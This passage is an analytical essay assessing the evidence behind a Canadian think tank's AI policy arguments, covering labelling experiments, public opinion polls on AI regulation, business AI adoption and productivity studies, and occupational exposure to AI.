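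Even for covered posts, the cost to a platform is uncertain. The number of people who remembered the posts fell by about 15 percent in one case and 36 percent in the other, which would matter to whoever made them. But a platform cares more about how long people stay and how many advertisements they see. Someone who skips one covered post may read the next, and the experiment did not measure total time on the platform or advertising revenue.

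Platforms' behaviour is consistent with the Dais's account but does not prove it. When *Human or AI?* came out, TikTok and YouTube relied on creators to declare AI-generated content, Meta combined declarations with automated detection, and X and Bluesky had no labels for it. No major platform used a full-screen label. Commercial motives could explain that, but platforms also have trouble detecting AI-generated content, and putting a full-screen label over every harmless AI picture would irritate people for little benefit.

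The submission then went further and applied the lesson to "large AI companies". But an experiment on Facebook posts cannot show whether a company that sells chatbot subscriptions, or the job-applicant ranking software that AIDA would have covered, will test its products properly. Such companies may well have their own conflicts of interest, but showing that would take evidence about their products.

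There is still a reasonable case for a minimum labelling standard, tested and enforced by someone other than the platforms, because platforms can choose a label that users barely notice and nothing in Canadian law stops them. Such a standard would not solve the hardest problem, which is deliberate deception. Lockhart and Tessono concede that asking users to declare AI-generated content does little when the person posting it wants to deceive. A legal duty to label would have the same weakness unless platforms could identify the content themselves.

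### Polls that ask about AI

The Dais cited its figure of nearly 70 percent in the same submission, in a passage about governing AI, but the survey question was about harmful content on online platforms. Respondents had no reason to think about hiring software, police facial recognition or the safety testing of advanced models, so their answers cannot show support for a general AI law.

Leger's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an online survey of 1,518 adults from August 22 to 25, 2025. Asked whether governments should regulate AI tools "to ensure they are used ethically and safely", 57 percent said yes, strongly, 28 percent said yes, somewhat, and 8 percent said no. Support was higher among people who had used AI (88 percent) than among those who had not (81 percent), so it does not come only from people who avoid the technology. Karadeglija (2025) noted in a report on the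 poll that a survey of this kind cannot have a true margin of error because the panel is not a random sample. Even so, the gap between 85 percent in favour and 8 percent against is wide enough to allow for considerable error.

This result is better evidence than the Dais's own survey that Canadians want AI regulation of some kind. The wording still encouraged agreement, since few people oppose ethical and safe use, and the question did not describe any particular law. In the same poll, 83 percent agreed that companies need to do more to regulate the proper use of AI. Many respondents evidently wanted both governments and companies to act, so it is hard to read the 85 percent as a rejection of self-regulation.

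McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, the Dais's partner on the AIDA submission, asked 1,454 people about a narrower subject in a survey between November 28 and December 7, 2025. *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 69 percent wanted stricter rules for how chatbots interact with young people, while 6 percent wanted looser ones. The Dais's 69 percent figure came from a quite different question, so the match is a coincidence. When a chatbot harms a young person, 56 percent would hold the AI company primarily responsible, compared with 12 percent for parents and 8 percent for government.

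The McGill survey covered specific measures in more detail, and support varied more. Between 74 and 80 percent of respondents backed safeguards such as age verification, parental oversight and limits on data collection, while a smaller majority, 60 percent, backed independent oversight. As in the Dais's 2024 survey, concrete protections had more support than the institution that would enforce them.

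None of these polls asked people what they would give up, such as whether they would show identification to open an account, wait longer for a new product, or accept that a platform will sometimes remove a lawful post by mistake. Age checks show how much this can matter. *Survey on Canadians' Preference for Social Media Age Verification Policies* (Chan, Wood-MacLean and colleagues, 2026) found that most Canadians thought a social media ban for young people would improve children's safety, but opinion was scattered on how to verify anyone's age, and one in five people were unsure. *OpenMedia Digital Safety Survey Findings* (Cha) reports that more than 2,500 people in OpenMedia's own community wanted both more accountability from platforms and stronger privacy protections. They are not a representative sample, but they illustrate how a person can sincerely support online safety rules and still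 oppose the checks needed to enforce them.

### The 69 percent in a minister's briefing

On June 11, 2026, the day after the culture minister introduced Bill C-34, his department had a note ready to help him answer questions about the bill in the House of Commons. Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026) describes Canadians as "overwhelmingly in favour of regulating online platforms" and cites the 69 percent figure from the Dais's survey, along with a Leger figure of 77 percent in favour of a tough approach to enforcement on social media and AI tools.

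Officials used the Dais's number more carefully here than the Dais had in its AI strategy submission, because Bill C-34, apart from its chatbot duties, is about the platforms that the survey covered.

The note is good evidence that officials knew of the survey and found it useful for defending the bill, but weak evidence that the survey shaped the bill. The figure appears in the background material, not in the minister's suggested lines, and the note dates from after the government had settled the bill's text. It also lists many other influences, including expert workshops, a citizens' assembly, laws in other countries and an advisory group that the government reconvened in March 2026. The bill's seven categories of harmful content closely follow those in Bill C-63, the failed Online Harms Act, which the government introduced almost a year before the 2025 survey.

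Earlier editions could have had some effect on Bill C-63, and the Dais has other ways of reaching officials. Showing that the survey changed policy would require evidence such as a drafting memo in which officials altered a provision because of it. Canadian Heritage also supported the research it was citing. Its Digital Citizen Contribution Program supported the 2024 edition of the survey, and the department partly funds the research network that paid for *Human or AI?*. This does not make the findings wrong, but a citation from a funder is weaker evidence of influence than one from a department with no stake in the work.

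## Whether trust and regulation would spread the use of AI

The Dais also makes an economic case for regulation. In its 2025 submission on the national AI strategy, it predicted that clear, coherent rules "will encourage companies to adopt more AI and digital technologies, not less". Such rules could reassure companies that a later law won't make the AI software they buy unusable. Customers and employees may also accept AI more readily if they trust someone to deal with any harm it causes.

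The Dais attributes the opposing view, that regulation stifles innovation and limits growth, to large AI companies and their supporters. This view is also plausible. Meeting AIDA's duties would probably have raised the price of job-applicant ranking software, and some employers would have gone without it. Regulation could encourage adoption by building trust and discourage it by raising prices, so the overall result depends on which effect is larger. The Dais has studied AI adoption in some detail, but its main studies of firms did not measure the effect of regulation.

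### Why most firms were not using AI

*Automation Nation?* (Lockhart, 2023) used a survey of businesses by Statistics Canada, the national statistical agency. The law required firms to answer, and 73 percent did. At the end of 2021, only 3.7 percent of firms with five or more employees used AI in any way. The share was 20 percent among firms with at least 100 employees and about 3 percent among those with fewer than 20. IBM had put Canadian adoption at 28 percent for the same year, but its sample overrepresented large businesses.

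By 2023, according to the Dais's submission, the overall adoption rate had reached nearly 7 percent, with 25.9 percent of large firms and 5.9 percent of small ones using AI. Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) puts the rate at 12.2 percent for 2025, double the year before, with another 14.5 percent of firms planning to adopt AI within 12 months. The 12.2 percent figure covers the use of AI to produce goods or deliver services, so it is not strictly comparable with the 2023 figures. A survey for the Privacy Commissioner put business use at 16 percent in 2025, the Western Standard reported. In August 2026, the Bank of Canada's *Canadian businesses’ use of AI* (2026) still described adoption as at an early stage for many businesses.

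In the 2021 survey, firms without AI also gave their reasons for not adopting it. Sixty-nine percent had identified no business need for it, and 28 percent did not know what tools were available. Cost and a lack of skills came next. Only 5 percent mentioned privacy or security, and 2 percent legal concerns.

The Dais interprets these answers as a sign that managers and staff know too little about AI to see what it could do for them. It also points to training. Lockhart found that firms that trained their technology staff were 16 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar firms.

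The 28 percent who did not know what was available are good evidence of a knowledge gap. The 69 percent are much more ambiguous, because a roofing company with six employees may understand AI well and have no use for it. Lockhart accepts that some small firms will decide against AI even with government help. The link with training is also ambiguous, since a firm may train its staff because it has already bought AI.

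In the 2026 analysis, Statistics Canada found that firms offering technology training were only 3 percentage points more likely to adopt AI, after accounting for their use of data analytics, cloud computing and robotics, among other things. The two analyses differ in several ways, but the result suggests that training is partly a sign that a firm is already good with technology.

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, was one of the three funders of *Automation Nation?*. The adoption figures come from Statistics Canada, so the funding gives little reason to doubt them. But AWS sells AI services and would benefit from Lockhart's recommendation that governments help build demand for AI. It would also prefer to think that firms reporting "no business need" for AI have overlooked a use for it.

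Neither interpretation shows that a lack of regulation held firms back. If they knew too little about AI, they needed advice or training, and if they had no use for it, a new law would not have created one. The 2 percent figure suggests that few firms were avoiding AI for fear of the law, but the government had not yet introduced AIDA, so the survey could not have measured any fear of that bill.

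The Dais's best defence is that a firm has no reason to ask a lawyer about AI until it has found a use for it. Lockhart expected regulation to matter more as adoption spread and argued that "appropriate and predictable guardrails" would help businesses invest with confidence. The Diversity Institute's *Bridging the AI Gap in Canadian SMEs* lists regulatory uncertainty among the barriers facing small and medium-sized firms, which could mean that these firms want clearer rules or fear strict ones.

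AI adoption doubled between 2024 and 2025, while AIDA stalled and died. Firms evidently didn't need a dedicated law to start using AI, although adoption might have grown faster with one.

Better evidence would come from cases where new rules apply to some organisations but not to similar ones. Ontario's Bill 194 may provide one. *Adoption Ready?* (Dobbs, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a first-of-its-kind law that will set AI requirements for provincial ministries, municipalities, schools and health-care providers. If Ontario municipalities then took up AI faster than similar ones in other provinces, that would support the Dais's claim, while slower uptake would support its opponents' claim.

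Statistics Canada could ask private firms that considered AI and dropped it whether unclear rules, strict rules or customer distrust influenced their decision. The certification programme in the federal strategy could be used to test the argument about trust. If certified products sold no better than similar uncertified ones, trust would look less important to adoption than the Dais believes.

### Whether AI made firms more productive

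The case for spreading AI assumes that firms benefit from it. Vu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Waiting for Takeoff* for firms that adopted AI in 2020 or 2021. They measured total factor productivity, which is roughly the output a firm produces beyond what would be expected from its labour, capital and other inputs.

They first used business records to estimate how inputs normally turn into revenue in each of 324 industries, and from this they calculated each firm's productivity. They then took the more than 2,000 firms that had answered Statistics Canada's technology survey in both 2019 and 2021, and compared those that had started using AI between the two surveys with those that used it in neither year.

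Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among AI adopters with the change among non-adopters. If productivity growth rose by one point among adopters and by three points among non-adopters, the estimated effect of AI would be minus two points. This estimate is valid only if growth in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

Firms that adopted AI were 10 to 35 percent more productive than other firms, but they had already been more productive before adopting it. In the main model, their productivity grew faster than other firms' in 2020 and more slowly in 2021 and 2022. The alternative models showed no significant effect on growth.

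The slower growth in the main model is not good evidence that AI did harm. The two groups' growth already differed significantly in 2017, before the adopters started using AI, which casts doubt on the assumption of parallel paths. The pandemic may also have affected them differently. The margins of error were based on just three groups of firms by size, too few for the technique to be reliable. Vu and colleagues reasonably concluded that the evidence was mixed and that AI was no quick fix for Canada's weak productivity.

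The 2026 Statistics Canada analysis reached a similar result. AI adopters had 16.8 percent higher labour productivity than comparable firms. The gap fell to 10.2 percent after the analysis accounted for how productive the firms had been before adopting AI, and to 5.1 percent, which was not statistically significant, after it also accounted for research spending, training and other technology. Both studies used the 2019 and 2021 surveys, so neither can show the effects of generative AI since the release of ChatGPT.

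Evidence on newer tools is thinner. In a KPMG survey covered by BNN Bloomberg (2025), only 2 percent of respondents said their companies were seeing a return on generative AI. C.D. Howe Institute's *AI Is Starting to Trend in Canada. Why Isn’t Productivity?* (2026) notes that clear gains have yet to appear in aggregate data across advanced economies. The gains may take time to appear. MIT Sloan describes a study in which productivity fell by 1.33 percentage points after firms adopted AI, but early adopters grew more strongly over time.

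If adopters gained little at first, many of the firms that saw no need for AI in 2021 may have been right. A firm that gives the same answer today is less likely to be right, because the tools have become far more capable.

### Which jobs AI might assist and which it might automate

Employees have their own reasons to distrust AI. The Dais argues that adoption will go badly if they expect employers to use it as "a careless excuse to eliminate jobs". Its research on AI exposure tries to identify whose work is most likely to change. Li and Dobbs (2025), in *Right Brain, Left Brain, AI Brain*, adapted methods from American researchers and the International Monetary Fund to about 500 Canadian occupations. The method has four steps:

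1. Take ten applications of AI, such as language modelling and image recognition, and score how closely each relates to the human abilities that jobs require. A similar Statistics Canada index uses 52 abilities.
2. Weight those scores by how much each ability matters in an occupation. The result is the occupation's AI exposure.
3. Score the occupation's "complementarity", meaning how far AI is likely to assist the worker instead of replacing the worker's tasks. This depends on the conditions of the work, such as responsibility for other people and the consequences of a mistake.
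4. Divide the occupations at the median on both scores, which makes four groups, and use the 2021 census to count the workers in each.

Data entry clerks receive invoices and forms, type the information into databases and check it for accuracy. Software that recognises images and text can do much of this, so their exposure is high. The work is highly structured, and a mistake seldom endangers anyone's health or safety, so their complementarity is low. The method therefore places them among the workers whose tasks AI is more likely to automate.

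Lawyers are also highly exposed, because AI can search for precedents and draft standard contracts. But they are responsible for their clients, and they negotiate and argue in court, so Li and Dobbs expect AI mainly to assist lawyers.

Across the labour force, 27 percent of workers were in highly exposed occupations that AI was more likely to assist, and 29 percent were in highly exposed occupations that it was more likely to automate. The other 43 percent had low exposure. Workers in the first group tended to have higher pay and more education, so AI could widen inequality.

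The method counts occupations above the median as highly exposed, so about half will always qualify, however good or bad AI becomes. The complementarity score also leaves out some ways of losing work. For example, a law firm whose partners use AI to draft contracts may hire fewer junior lawyers, even though the partners remain responsible for the result. Some placements look odd, such as managers in health care falling into the group more likely to face automation. Li and Dobbs advise readers to concentrate on broad clusters and call their analysis "directional rather than predictive".

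Li and Dobbs also examined 13 million online job postings from January 2018 to July 2024. By 2024, postings for the highly exposed, more automatable jobs had fallen slightly below their 2018 level, but they did not find clear evidence that AI was polarising the job market. Statistics Canada later found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of AI exposure, although the number of workers under 30 in coding-intensive jobs stagnated.

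### The public service, banks and the arts

Dobbs and colleagues applied the method to Canada's 1.1 million public sector workers. In *Adoption Ready?*, they put 58 percent of federal public servants in highly exposed occupations that AI was more likely to automate, compared with 29 percent of all Canadian workers. The Dais's strategy submission gives the federal figure as 59 percent. The federal share is high mainly because the government employs so many administrative assistants, accountants and other office staff. The share was 31 percent among municipal workers, who include many police officers and firefighters.

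About 235,000 people, or 58 percent of the federal workforce in the 2021 census, work in occupations where AI could take over many of the typical tasks. A government looking for savings might treat that figure as a target, and Prime Minister Carney has already told his cabinet to deploy AI "at scale" to spend less on government operations. The Dais rejects this use of the figure, writing that it does not believe 59 percent of federal jobs "can or should be automated". Most jobs also include tasks that AI could not take over. An employment insurance officer, for instance, might use AI to spot suspicious claims, but someone would still have to review the honest claims it flagged by mistake.

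Dobbs and colleagues want governments to publish plain-language AI strategies, consult unions and start by using AI for repetitive, low-risk tasks. They also recommend planning for displaced workers, which implies that they expect some job losses.

Exposure is higher still in finance, where Vu and Laghaei (2026) found in *Banking on AI* that 98 percent of the roughly 816,000 workers were in highly exposed occupations, including 73 percent in occupations that AI was more likely to automate. They compared this with data on how people used two AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. People often used them to answer customers' questions and write correspondence, but seldom to verify records or monitor cash. Vu and Laghaei concluded that generative AI was poorly suited to the sector's core numerical work and that banks should use it mainly for customer service and routine support.

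That conclusion needs caution because the usage data came from studies published in 2025 and covered everyone who used the assistants, not just people in finance. Models have since become much better at numerical work. Even in that data, analysing financial records was among the more common uses of Claude.

Finance is closely regulated, yet 10 percent of its firms used AI by early 2024, the fifth-highest rate of any sector. Strict rules can therefore coexist with fairly high adoption, though the sector's large firms probably explain much of that adoption. Vu and Laghaei advise accountants and financial advisers not to use generative AI where it might put them in breach of professional standards, so regulation does reduce adoption in those cases, and it probably should.

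The creative sector employs about 690,000 people and contributes some $65 billion to the economy. Vu and Laghaei (2026), in *The Art in Artificial Intelligence*, found that generative AI could raise the sector's productivity but posed significant risks to creative workers, including to their jobs, pay and intellectual property. Statistics Canada (2026) reports that 36 percent of information and cultural businesses were using AI by the second quarter of 2025, and that about 6 percent of those businesses had cut employment because of it. That figure probably doesn't count freelancers, such as illustrators, who lost commissions.

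### Training, computing power and sovereignty

The rest of the Dais's 2025 submission covers what Canada would need to use AI widely without depending too much on other countries. On training, the Dais proposed a national AI literacy strategy for people of all ages, starting in schools, and regular tracking of AI's effects on jobs. These proposals follow from its belief that there is a knowledge gap, and they would be useful even if the Dais has overestimated it.

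The Dais said that Canada has less publicly owned computing capacity than any other G7 country. It wanted Ottawa to build Canadian-owned capacity for the most sensitive uses, such as national security, and to share other facilities with allies. It advised Canada to use its strength in clean energy rather than try to compete in advanced chips. It also asked the government to define "AI sovereignty" before spending money on it, and to fund Canadian alternatives in critical fields such as health and defence.

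Some of the Dais's goals conflict in practice. The quickest way for a small company to adopt AI is usually to buy an American product, but the submission itself warns that greater use of AI could leave Canada "beholden to foreign technology companies and governments". Canadian alternatives may cost more or work less well, at least at first. Stronger copyright protection would help illustrators but could make AI tools more expensive for everyone else. Testing the applicant-ranking software for bias would protect applicants but delay its sale. These measures may well be worthwhile, but the Dais has not shown that they would also increase AI adoption.
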